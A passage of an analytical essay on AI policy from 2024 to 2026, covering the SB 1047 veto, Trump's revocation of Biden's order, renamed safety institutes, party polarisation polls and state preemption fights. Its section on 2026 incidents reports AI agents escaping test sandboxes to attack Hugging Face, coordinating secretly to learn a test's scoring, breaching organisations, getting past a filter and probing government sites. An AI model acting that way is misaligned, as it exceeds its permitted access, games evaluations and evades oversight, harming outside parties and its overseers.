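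The veto delayed transparency requirements by one year and outside checking by about two. For legal liability it has been a defeat so far, because California still has no law that specifically requires frontier developers to take reasonable care against catastrophe or forbids them to release a model that poses an unreasonable risk. Since the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI has wanted SB 53 to cover training, as SB 1047 would have done. SB 1047 might not have prevented the attack, because it would mostly have required companies to write a safety plan and follow it, and OpenAI already had one. But if OpenAI's own carelessness had caused the damage, the attorney general could have sued under SB 1047 for a share of what the model cost to train, whereas SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation.

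## Why governments turned from safety to competitiveness in 2025

California passed a weaker safety law a year after the veto, and national governments seemed to retreat much further. In 2025 Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's order on AI, and his vice-president dismissed "hand-wringing about safety". Britain and the United States removed the word "safety" from the names of their AI institutes, and the European Commission dropped a proposed law on liability for harm caused by AI. If the warnings of 2023 provoked all this, it is the largest harm that supporters of the early caution can point to. The officials responsible published their reasons, so readers can check whether they mention the warnings.

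### The order that Trump revoked

Biden signed his order on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. It required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to share their safety test results with the government, under a Cold War law that lets a president direct industry for national defence. According to Defense One (2024), it also led to guidance on how federal agencies use AI in decisions such as who gets benefits, and to a rule against discrimination in health programmes. So only part of the order concerned catastrophe, but that part reflected the worries of people who warn about AI risk, since its definition of the covered models included systems that might escape human control through deception.

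Trump was promising to scrap the order soon after Biden signed it, according to Fortune (2024). In July 2024 the Republican Party (2024) put the promise into its platform, in two sentences between passages on cryptocurrency and space. The party complained that the order "hinders AI Innovation, and imposes Radical Leftwing ideas", and said it wanted AI rooted in free speech. It mentioned neither AI catastrophe nor the people who warn of it. The threats to the country's "very survival" listed in the platform's preamble are the open border, the weak economy, limits on energy production and a depleted military. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls the pledge an unsurprising backlash against making AI law by executive decree (*GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters*).

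Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. CounselStack, a legal database, places the revocation in subsection (ggg) of a longer order, which implies that fifty-eight items came before it. Trump was revoking Biden's orders in bulk, so this is poor evidence that he was particularly angry about AI warnings.

Trump gave his own reasons three days later in a second order, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He wanted AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas" and American dominance for the sake of prosperity and national security. The order uses the word "safe" only when it cites the title of Biden's order, which he had revoked. He told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and undo whatever stood in the way of his aims. He gave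 the budget office 60 days to revise two memos on the government's own use of AI, and his advisers 180 days to write an action plan.

The practical loss was that Biden's order no longer required developers to report their test results to the government, though they could still share them.

### Vance's speech in Paris

J.D. Vance came much closer to attacking the warnings. On 11 February 2025 he told the AI Action Summit in Paris that he had not come to discuss AI safety, "which was the title of the conference a couple of years ago", a jab at the Bletchley summit and the alarm that had produced it. Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025) also quotes him as saying that the AI future "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". He refused to sign the summit's final statement (Deseret News, 2025). Adamson and Madhani (2025) of the Associated Press described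 the speech as a rebuke to Europe's efforts to curb AI's risks.

This is the best evidence in any of these official statements that the warnings did political damage, but it's not entirely clear what Vance meant by safety. He objected to European rules on removing online content and protecting personal data, and to image generators that had drawn George Washington as a black man. He said that when a huge established company asks for safety regulations, politicians should ask whom they would benefit. Altman's request for licences in 2023 had made that an easy argument to make. Vance spent the most time on fears about jobs, telling industry leaders who talk of replacing workers that they were missing the point, and he never mentioned extinction or loss of control.

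By 2025, people used "AI safety" for so many different worries that a politician who disliked content moderation could attack them all with one phrase.

Vance also qualified his position, saying that not "all concerns about safety go out the window" (Hodges, 2025, *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*). According to a fuller text posted by lmmx (2025), *Transcript of JD Vance remarks at Paris AI Summit*, he ended by comparing AI to a sword that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, dangerous in the wrong hands and useful in the right ones.

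### Two institutes under new names

Three days after that speech, Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The government's press release of 14 February, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, presents this as good for growth and quotes Kyle's promise that the institute's work "won't change". Its researchers would go on studying how AI could help people make chemical and biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. They would also work with the Home Office in a new team on criminal misuse, including AI-made images of child sexual abuse. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

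TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* points out that "safety" is broader than "security", since it also covers misinformation from chatbots and AI's effects on society. It also cites TechCrunch's observation that the government's Plan for Change relied heavily on AI but never used the words "harm", "safety" or "threat". So the institute kept its concern with AI risk, and the worries it set aside were mostly those of AI ethics researchers, who had complained in 2023 that talk of extinction would crowd theirs out. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee ten days after the renaming, Kyle (2025) said that other programmes in his department dealt with bias. He also cited the International AI Safety Report and warned that future risks might come "from the models themselves". Kyle was probably not trying to distance himself from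 the warnings of 2023, since Yoshua Bengio, who led the report, was one of their best-known signatories. In a written statement to MPs the same day, Kyle said the new name matched what the team had "always focused on".

Britain's delay of AI legislation was a more serious retreat than the institute's change of name. Labour's 2024 manifesto had promised binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models, but the Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had put off the bill to stay in step with the Trump administration. The institute could therefore continue testing models only if the companies cooperated.

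The American institute changed more. On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that national security had long been a pretext for "censorship and regulations". The complaint was odd, because the institute had never had the power to regulate anyone. It had relied on voluntary agreements with developers, and CAISI would do the same. It would also stay in the same federal standards agency and test for the same dangers in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry.

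CAISI's staff also took on new duties: comparing American models with those of adversaries, looking for backdoors in foreign systems, and guarding American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. Their tests would concentrate on "demonstrable risks", which leaves little room to test for a loss of control that nobody has yet seen. On this point, critics of extinction warnings got something they wanted.

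People who followed the institute disagreed about how much this mattered. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, an article for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, relays the view that the core mission had survived under a new name. Carvao (2025), writing at Harvard's Kennedy School, saw a shift from reducing long-term risk towards speed and competitiveness. Carvao is right about the purpose officials now gave for the work, but MacKenzie's account better fits the work itself.

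### The European proposal

The European Commission proposed a law on AI liability in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT was released. It would have made it easier for people harmed by an AI system to sue, by making companies disclose evidence and by letting courts presume in some cases that the company's fault had caused the harm. On 11 February 2025, the day Vance spoke, the Commission adopted a work programme that listed the proposal for withdrawal. Its stated reason was that it foresaw no agreement.

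Officials would have started writing the annual programme well before that date, so the timing doesn't show that they gave in to Washington. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told the Financial Times that Europe was cutting red tape to become more competitive, not because of American pressure. She would have had reason to say this even if American pressure had played a part. But the proposal had little support among member states, and nobody had argued for it by warning of extinction.

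### What the Action Plan kept

Trump's advisers delivered the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025. The plan opens with a "race to achieve global dominance", calls Biden's policies dangerous, and promises to reject "radical climate dogma and bureaucratic red tape". It recommends that officials remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's voluntary guide to managing AI risks, and that they buy language models only from developers who keep them free of ideological bias. It also recommends that agencies consider withholding some AI funding from states with burdensome rules, though it says states can still pass "prudent" ones.

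Much of the rest of America's AI Action Plan would have pleased people who worry about AI risk. According to the plan, the inner workings of frontier systems "are poorly understood", which makes the systems' behaviour hard to predict. It proposed a research programme on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control and robustness, led by the Pentagon's research agency together with CAISI. It also called for CAISI to test frontier models for dangers involving weapons and cyberattacks, and for federal agencies to recruit leading AI researchers and plan their response to AI failures. Any institution with federal research money would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders and check customers, and the requirement would be enforced instead of relying on "voluntary attestation".

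*America's AI Action Plan* justified the control research by its military value, since a commander can't rely on a system whose behaviour nobody can predict. It never mentioned extinction. An advocate who cared only about the research could accept that, and might even prefer it, but one who wanted binding limits on developers got none. Even the welcome parts were only goals, which the law firm McDermott's summary, *White House releases “America’s AI Action Plan”*, describes as nonbinding.

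The warnings could have influenced policy even though these documents don't mention extinction. David Sacks, one of the plan's three signatories, had repeatedly criticized "doomers" elsewhere. Andreessen and Horowitz, who had attacked talk of AI catastrophe and then endorsed Trump, were among the administration's most prominent supporters in the industry. Resentment of the warnings could have reached policy through such people without anyone writing it down. If it did, measures against catastrophe should have suffered the most.

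### Rules that had nothing to do with extinction

Governments treated other AI rules at least as harshly in the same period.

| Measure | Main concern | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's duty to report safety tests | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| Biden-era memos on the government's use of AI | Errors and discrimination in public services | Trump ordered their revision in January 2025 |
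| EU liability proposal | Any harm caused by AI | The Commission moved to withdraw it in February 2025 |
| Colorado's AI law | Discrimination in decisions such as hiring and housing | The state's legislators postponed it in August 2025 |
| EU duties for "high-risk" uses | Discrimination, product safety, basic rights | A law in force since July 2026 postpones them to December 2027 and August 2028 |
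| EU duties for the most capable general-purpose models | Severe risks, including loss of control | They began to apply in August 2025 |
| Model testing by the British and American institutes | Weapons and cyberattacks | It continued under new names |
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophe | Newsom signed it in September 2025 |

Opponents of the Colorado law complained of its cost and said it would force companies to distort their models. Trump made the second complaint in his December 2025 order against state AI laws, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), where he also boasts of having revoked his predecessor's "attempt to paralyze this industry". Nobody had defended Colorado's law by saying that AI might kill everyone. Its supporters had written it to address harms that people already suffer, as critics of extinction warnings recommend,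 but it fared worse than SB 53.

Europe offers the cleaner comparison because one law, the AI Act, covers both AI risk and present harms. The duties closest to AI risk came into force on time, and the EU's code of practice for companies names loss of control as a risk to assess. Governments delayed the duties on hiring software, credit scoring and similar uses through a new law, the Digital Omnibus. That law also banned AI-made intimate images and child sexual abuse material, so concern about present harms still had some influence.

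This pattern has a simple explanation that doesn't reflect well on the warners. Rules about catastrophe bind a few very large companies, while rules about high-risk uses bind thousands of employers, banks and manufacturers, who all have representatives to complain to. The list is also short, and SB 1047 could count as a counterexample. Another possibility is that alarm about extinction soured politicians on AI rules of every kind, so that unrelated laws on discrimination lost support too. That's hard to rule out in Washington but unlikely in Brussels, where the complaint was about the total weight of regulation, including the data protection law adopted in 2016.

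### China, growth and a new president

Republicans had promised to repeal Biden's order six months before the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, the model people often use to explain the turn. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day R1 came out, before most politicians had heard of the model. R1 matched leading American systems at what appeared to be a much lower cost, and a week after its release Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of its market value in a day. DeepSeek probably had more influence on later policy. In the July plan, officials encourage open models built on "American values", ask CAISI to test Chinese models for Communist Party talking points, and call for tighter controls on chip exports. *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (Ford, 2025) describes the whole policy as aimed at supremacy in the race with China.

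Rivalry with China also predated DeepSeek. Andreessen had already used it as an argument in 2023, and he could have done so even if nobody had signed an open letter. The warnings may even have helped that argument, as Landau-Taylor and Marcus complained, though private briefings could have done the same.

European governments were worried about economic growth. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, published a report for the Commission that blamed heavy regulation, including the AI Act, for some of Europe's weakness in technology. Britain's government had made growth its central promise and published a plan for AI a week before Trump took office. The report and the plan both came before DeepSeek's success and Vance's speech.

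The change of president explains most of the American turn. Fortune noted in 2024 that AI had not become a top concern for voters, so warnings about AI risk can't have decided the election. Trump would very likely have revoked Biden's order even if it had covered only discrimination and government purchasing, because those were the parts his party complained about. The warnings plausibly helped to win the order's reporting requirement. If so, its repeal left advocates where they would have been without it, apart from any ill will they had picked up.

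That ill will is hard to measure from official texts. The warnings led to a conference that Vance mocked, and they probably made American officials prefer to avoid the word "safety". Yet Kyle, whose government had no dispute with Bengio, dropped the word too.

### The incidents of 2026 and the return of safety

Governments had begun to turn back toward safety before the worst incidents of 2026. A US order that June provided for voluntary review of AI models. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face a month later, so the attack can't explain the order. By June the British institute had reported that models were quickly getting better at carrying out cyberattacks on their own, and this may have influenced officials who would have ignored an essay about superintelligence. A voluntary review was still much weaker than the duty Trump had revoked.

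The attack took place between 11 and 13 July, while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills in what it thought was an isolated environment. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible. METR, which investigated with access from OpenAI, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly separate agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack, and they seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked. The incident shows a large group of agents cooperating against the intentions of the people who ran them, though it is quite different from the story of an AI that wants power.

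Other cases followed. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, and it reported a fourth incident in September. On 20 September an agent that OpenAI was training got past a filter and reached a chatbot outside the company. OpenAI then said it would pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they could operate tools. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had also probed US government websites over the summer.

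Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, responded to the Hugging Face breach by opening an inquiry. The Federal Trade Commission confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating the leading laboratories, though Axios reported that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack.

Trump was slower to move. On 12 September Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down, and Altman and Musk endorsed it. Within two days Trump answered that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. But on 25 September, after a summit with Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies, among them OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed a White House accord on superintelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside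 auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it, and in the same week he promised never to "stifle" AI.

Officials in Washington were talking about AI safety again within two years of dropping the subject. But neither the June order nor the accord restored the one legal duty that Biden's order had placed on developers.

Europe's governments changed less. The law postponing the EU's duties for high-risk AI systems took effect eleven days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, too late for anyone to reconsider it. In Britain, a government update on AI published on 7 September listed no bill on frontier models, and a parliamentary committee called for one a week later. By June, the AI Security Institute had become part of the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government. The institute describes its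 mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, which would also have suited its old name, the AI Safety Institute.

The order of events in September suggests that the incidents, rather than the warnings, caused Washington's shift. Trump dismissed Amodei's essay almost at once, and he signed the accord only after OpenAI had admitted that its agents were loose on government websites. But the White House can't have negotiated with six companies and a foreign power in a few days, so some of the talks were probably under way while he was still dismissing the warnings. Company heads had also asked for rules, OpenAI's on 9 September and Amodei three days later, which would have made the accord easier for Trump to sign.

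The warnings may already have taught people what such an incident would mean. An official in 2022 who heard that software had broken into a company during a test would probably have treated it as a security failure and asked who was to blame. By 2026 officials had heard for three years that AI systems might act against their makers, and they put the matter on the agenda of a summit with China. Trump's staff chose the term "superintelligence" for both the dialogue and the accord. It was the title of Bostrom's 2014 book, but companies had since adopted it to sell their products, so the choice may owe as much to marketing as to alarm. In its statement, China called the talks simply a dialogue on AI.

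## Whether AI risk has become a party issue

If one change of president could undo most of Washington's AI policy, AI risk may already be turning into one party's cause. People who compared AI risk to climate change feared this above all, because better arguments seldom reverse a partisan split.

Polls can measure at least three relevant attitudes: how worried people are about AI, whether they want the government to regulate it, and how far they trust particular companies, parties or governments. These can polarise separately. A Republican may fear AI but oppose regulation on principle, and a Democrat may want strict rules but not trust Trump's officials to write them. Since 2021 the three attitudes have shifted at different times and sometimes in opposite directions.

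### A gap older than the warnings

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) provides the best baseline. It reports a survey that put the same questions to elected officials of American counties, cities and townships in two waves, 524 of them in the spring of 2022 and 504 in May and June 2023. ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the pause letter all came out between the waves, and the extinction statement appeared during the second.

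The share of Republican officials who thought the government should regulate AI rose from 43% to 68%, while the share of Democrats rose from 75% to 84%. The gap between the parties therefore narrowed from 32 points in 2022, when few county commissioners were likely to have heard warnings of extinction by AI, to 16 points when those warnings were at their loudest. The earlier gap looks like the parties' usual disagreement about regulation. Officials of both parties gave similar answers to most questions about how AI would affect the country, but Democrats were more supportive of remedies such as antitrust law, audits of hiring software and a stronger safety net.

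This doesn't show that the warnings won Republicans over. ChatGPT came out during the same period, and Hatz and colleagues say they can't rule out other influences. Democrats started at 75% and had less room to rise, so some narrowing was likely whatever changed people's minds. Local officials are also far removed from national politics. Most of them thought they were unlikely to make any decisions about AI in the next few years, so lobbyists had little reason to visit them.

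The survey's second wave ended before Biden's order, Andreessen's manifesto and the Republican platform. If the warnings made regulation a party issue slowly, by provoking people who then won over the Republican leadership, the survey ended too early to detect it. But its results are hard to reconcile with the idea that Republicans heard talk of extinction and reacted against it.

### Worry has changed sides

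Among the general public, Republicans were for some years more worried about AI than Democrats, but by 2025 the two parties were about equally worried. The Pew Research Center regularly asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports that 59% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats were more concerned than excited in 2023. (Pew counts independents with the party they lean towards.) When Pew asked 5,023 adults in June 2025, the figures were 50% and 51%. The share of Democrats had risen from 31% in 2021.

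In the year of the open letters, worry about AI was more common on the right. Pew's researchers call the parties "equally concerned" in 2025, but Republican worry was falling and Democratic worry was rising, so the equal levels may have been temporary. In the 2026 Axios Harris poll of company reputations, 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year (The Washington Times, 2026).

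The parties were further apart by the autumn. In an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll of 2,545 adults between 9 and 13 October, 63% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans said AI was bad for society, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Pew asked a different question, so the two polls are not one series, but the direction is the same. The most likely explanation is that Republicans became less worried after their president took up AI as a national project, and that Democrats grew warier for the same reason. None of these polls tested this directly.

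The October poll also covered extinction, so it is the closest of these surveys to AI risk itself. A third of Americans said the growth of AI carried a high risk of human extinction, including 40% of Democrats, 34% of independents and 24% of Republicans. The 16-point gap between the parties is the same as on whether AI is bad for society. The gap was 30 points on the risk of greater economic inequality, which 66% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans called high. If the extinction framing had done the most to make AI a party issue, we would expect extinction to divide the parties most. But they are much further apart on inequality, which they disagreed about long before chatbots existed.

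Extinction still worries only a minority in each party. Majorities in both saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computers, eliminate many jobs and leave people unable to make their own decisions.

### Support for rules

In every 2026 poll that asked about regulation, most Republicans wanted more of it or put safeguards first. Early in the year, the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked whether the government had done too little to regulate AI (ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse*). *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports a Fox News poll run jointly by a Democratic and a Republican firm. The AI Policy Institute, a Washington group, asked about a formal government review of the most advanced models before their wide release (Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans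 feel about AI?*). In October, an Atlanta Journal-Constitution poll asked Georgia voters whether the government should do more or leave companies to regulate themselves (*Georgians want government to regulate AI; most oppose data centers*, 2026).

| Poll, 2026 | Sample | View | Republicans | Democrats | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg (ScienceBlog), February–March | 1,330 adult citizens | Government has done too little | 53% | 77% | 24 |
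| Fox News (Balara), 15–18 May | 1,002 registered voters | Protecting the public comes before promoting innovation | 77% | 83% | 6 |
| AI Policy Institute (Star-Telegram), 10–11 June | 1,007 likely voters | Government should formally review the most advanced models | 64% | 76% | 12 |
| Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 7–15 October | 1,000 likely voters in Georgia | Government should do more | 61% | 82% | 21 |
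| ABC, Post and Ipsos (The Pulse of NH), 9–13 October | 2,545 adults | Federal government is not doing enough | 54% | 80% | 26 |

The partisan gap seems to depend more on a poll's wording than on its date. The two widest gaps came from questions about whether the federal government had done enough, which in 2026 was partly a question about Donald Trump. The narrowest came when pollsters asked people to choose a priority or judge a specific rule. The comparison isn't conclusive because it draws on five pollsters with different samples, but it suggests that some of the gap reflects opinions of the president rather than of regulation.

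ScienceBlog overstates the agreement when it says that the party gap "shrinks to almost nothing" on AI regulation, since its own figures show a 24-point gap. Its 65-point gap for AI comes from a different question, which asked whether Kamala Harris would have done a better job than Trump. The Annenberg researchers found bigger gaps on that question for immigration (75 points) and inflation (76). On AI, 24% thought the two would have done about the same, compared with 7% on immigration. So people had certainly begun to divide by party on AI, but less than on older issues.

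The parties did divide over whether the United States should coordinate AI regulation with other countries. In the Fox News poll, about six in ten Democrats wanted it to do so, and about six in ten Republicans wanted it to act alone. This matters a great deal to people worried about AI risk because a worldwide moratorium of the kind Yudkowsky proposed would need the agreement of rival powers. Republican voters who favour testing American models may well reject a treaty, and Trump expressed a similar view in September when he said his government rejected any "globalist scheme of control".

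### Trust follows the White House

The clearest reversal is in trust. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* reports the share of each party with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, or in companies to develop and use it responsibly. It compares 2024 with a survey of 17 to 23 February 2026.

| Little or no confidence in | Republicans, 2024 | Democrats, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 | Democrats, 2026 |
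|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI | 70% | 54% | 61% | 74% |
| US companies to use AI responsibly | 60% | 59% | 53% | 65% |

Republicans were more sceptical of the government than Democrats in 2024, when Biden was in office, but the reverse was true under Trump. The change had begun by March 2025, when Pew asked 3,605 adults whether they trusted the United States to regulate AI, and 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats said they did. Democrats trusted the European Union more than the United States.

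People seem to trust a regulator when their own party runs it, and they would probably answer the same way about food safety or banks, so these answers don't show polarisation over AI risk. This partisan trust still matters for AI risk, because a Democrat in Congress who wants a strong federal AI agency would for now be putting it under officials appointed by Trump.

Opinions of AI companies have also split by party. In the Axios Harris poll, OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. John Gerzema, who heads the Harris Poll, said that the AI companies had all shifted to the right "with the exception of Anthropic". Anthropic, in the poll for the first time, had a gap of 1 point.

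That result is some evidence against the view that talking about catastrophe marks the speaker as a Democrat. Anthropic warns about AI more than its rivals do, and earlier in 2026 the Trump administration had ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. If warnings made any company look partisan to voters, Anthropic should have been the one. But a company's reputation depends on many things besides its warnings, and the score covers a single year, with no earlier figure for comparison.

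Neither party has a secure lead on AI. In mid-September Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, reported a New York Times and Siena poll in which voters trusted Republicans slightly more than Democrats to handle AI. Two weeks later Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) reported a Democratic lead of 42% to 29%. In the October ABC poll Democrats led by 26% to 19%, with 49% trusting neither, whereas in April the parties had been roughly level. Trump spent part of those weeks attacking people who wanted AI to slow down, but the pollsters also asked different questions, so the shift may be smaller than it looks. Of the seven issues Quinnipiac asked about, AI had the largest share of voters who saw no difference between the parties or had no opinion, at 29%, compared with 9% on immigration.

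### The vote of ninety-nine to one

Hatz and colleagues cite research showing that on polarised issues people tend to take their opinions from their own party's politicians. If that holds for AI, politicians' current positions are a better guide to future public opinion than this year's polls.

Senate Republicans and Democrats voted 99 to 1 in the early hours of 1 July 2025 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from Trump's tax and spending bill. The House had put a ten-year moratorium in the bill. Ted Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, led a rewrite to satisfy the Senate's rules, and under his version states that kept regulating AI risked losing internet grants. The Republican Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee negotiated a milder, five-year version with him but abandoned the deal less than 24 hours later. According to Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing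 state AI moratorium* (2025), she then proposed removing the whole provision, together with the Republican Susan Collins and the Democrats Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey.

Blackburn explained on the Senate floor that Congress had failed to pass online privacy laws or her bills on AI and creative work, "but you know who has passed it? It is our states" (IAPP, the association of privacy professionals). Tennessee and other Republican states had laws they wanted to keep, and some Republican senators also objected to the threat to the grants (Axios, 2025). Arkansas governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders called the result a monumental win for Republican governors, according to PBS. Parents whose children had died after online harms had also written to senators. One was Megan Garcia, who says a chatbot pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself.

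The opponents of the moratorium talked about states' rights, money and children. In these accounts, none of them gave extinction as a reason, so the vote is good evidence that Republicans will defend state AI laws but doesn't show much about their views on AI risk. The margin also exaggerates the agreement, because Cruz voted to remove his own provision once its defeat was certain. He blamed "outside interests" for its failure. The main dispute had taken place over the previous days, mostly among Republicans. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) counted David Sacks, his White House colleague Michael Kratsios, Microsoft and Meta among the losers. The same day, the Senate passed the rest of the bill 51 to 50, with Vance breaking the tie (Inside Privacy).

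### Trump's order and what became of it

Trump tried again without Congress on 11 December 2025, when he ordered the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department was to list the laws it found too burdensome, and states with "onerous" ones would lose access to part of a federal broadband fund. According to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025), California had the most to lose because it had passed more AI rules than any other state since 2016.

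Six months later, the states were regulating AI more. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) describes them as going ahead despite the warning, and The News International's *States press ahead with AI laws despite Trump's warning* (2026) cites a Future of Privacy Forum count showing more state AI bills than the year before. Connecticut's Democratic governor signed a broad AI law over the objections of the technology companies' trade association.

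Colorado is the administration's best claim to success against state AI laws. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department sued over the state's law against discrimination by AI systems, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the Democratic governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement. But Colorado's legislators had postponed the law months before Trump signed his order, so local business pressure may have been enough to weaken it. In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a draft policy statement saying that such laws conflict with federal rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that, at the end of November, the administration's attempts to override state laws rested on an executive order, a proposed framework and a draft statement, none of which is a statute.

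Congress was meanwhile working on a bipartisan version. In June Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft that combined a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development with twice-yearly audits of the leading laboratories. Unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats rejected it (Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026)), and a safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)).

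The FRONTIER Act, which the pair introduced in July, covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the bill would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers regarding transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reporting. It would not affect states' protections for children or their rules for businesses that use AI.

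That choice of subjects shows that the 2025 vote may do little to protect laws about catastrophe. Blackburn, the governors and the parents mostly wanted to save laws on children, privacy and consumers, and the FRONTIER Act would let states keep most of those. The laws it would limit are the kind that people worried about AI risk have spent years trying to pass, and an alliance built on child safety has less reason to fight for them.

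Democrats then won both chambers in November, in an election on which groups on both sides of the AI question spent heavily. Trahan began rewriting the bill so that states could keep any rule stricter than the federal one, which its supporters call a floor. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her version also adds disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors. It also reports that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not signed on to the changes. If she does, a bill that began with sponsors from both parties will reach the new House as a Democratic bill.

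But Republicans outside Washington have not united behind a single national rulebook. On 22 November the National Governors Association, which includes both parties, asked Congress to let Washington handle national and international risks while leaving states room to protect consumers, workers and children (PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*). Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, has proposed a state law requiring AI companies to publish safety protocols and report incidents. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes him on a three-year ban: "Three years is a lifetime in AI." The month after Democrats won the election, the House had a new bipartisan caucus on AI safety, chaired by two Democrats and a Republican, Nathaniel Moran of Texas.

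### Populists and business allies

Many of these disputes are between populists and supporters of business more than between parties. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, has long attacked the technology executives who became Trump's allies, and in September 2026 he shared a stage with Bernie Sanders. The two don't agree on everything. NPR's *Why Steve Bannon sided with Sanders, not Trump, on AI* (2026) reports that Bannon wants to regulate AI, possibly through something like the old Atomic Energy Commission, and to cut China off from American technology, but not to halt American development. He also suspects that the laboratories now asking for rules want a "moat" against competitors. Investors first made the charge of regulatory capture against safety advocates, and Bannon now raises it about the laboratories, though he wants stricter rules than the investors do.

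He is not alone. Amy Kremer, who founded Women for Trump, told a crowd protesting against a data centre in a solidly Republican county of West Virginia that conservatives could "stand up and push back". The Irish Times' *Maga base exasperated as Trump embraces AI* (2026) describes her as one of many such figures, and says that some of them believe AI could destroy humanity. Trump's own pollster, Tony Fabrizio, warned candidates in a leaked memo that unqualified support for more data centres was "a losing position". Some conservatives blamed the president's stance on the influence of Sacks and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Senator Josh Hawley was pressing the case in Congress, and Raw Story's *MAGA senator creating a mess for Trump over president's newest obsession* (2026), citing Politico, says his "populist push" exposed a split in the party.

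Democrats are similarly divided, though more quietly. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez want to stop data centre construction, while Newsom vetoed SB 1047 with Pelosi's support. In September, Winsor (2026) complained in *‘Smart Republicans Are Terrified’* that Democratic leaders seemed reluctant to take on the technology companies even though voters of every kind wanted them to, and that neither party had claimed the issue. He is a commentator who wanted them to claim it. Two months later, Democrats won an election in which many of their candidates had campaigned against data centres.

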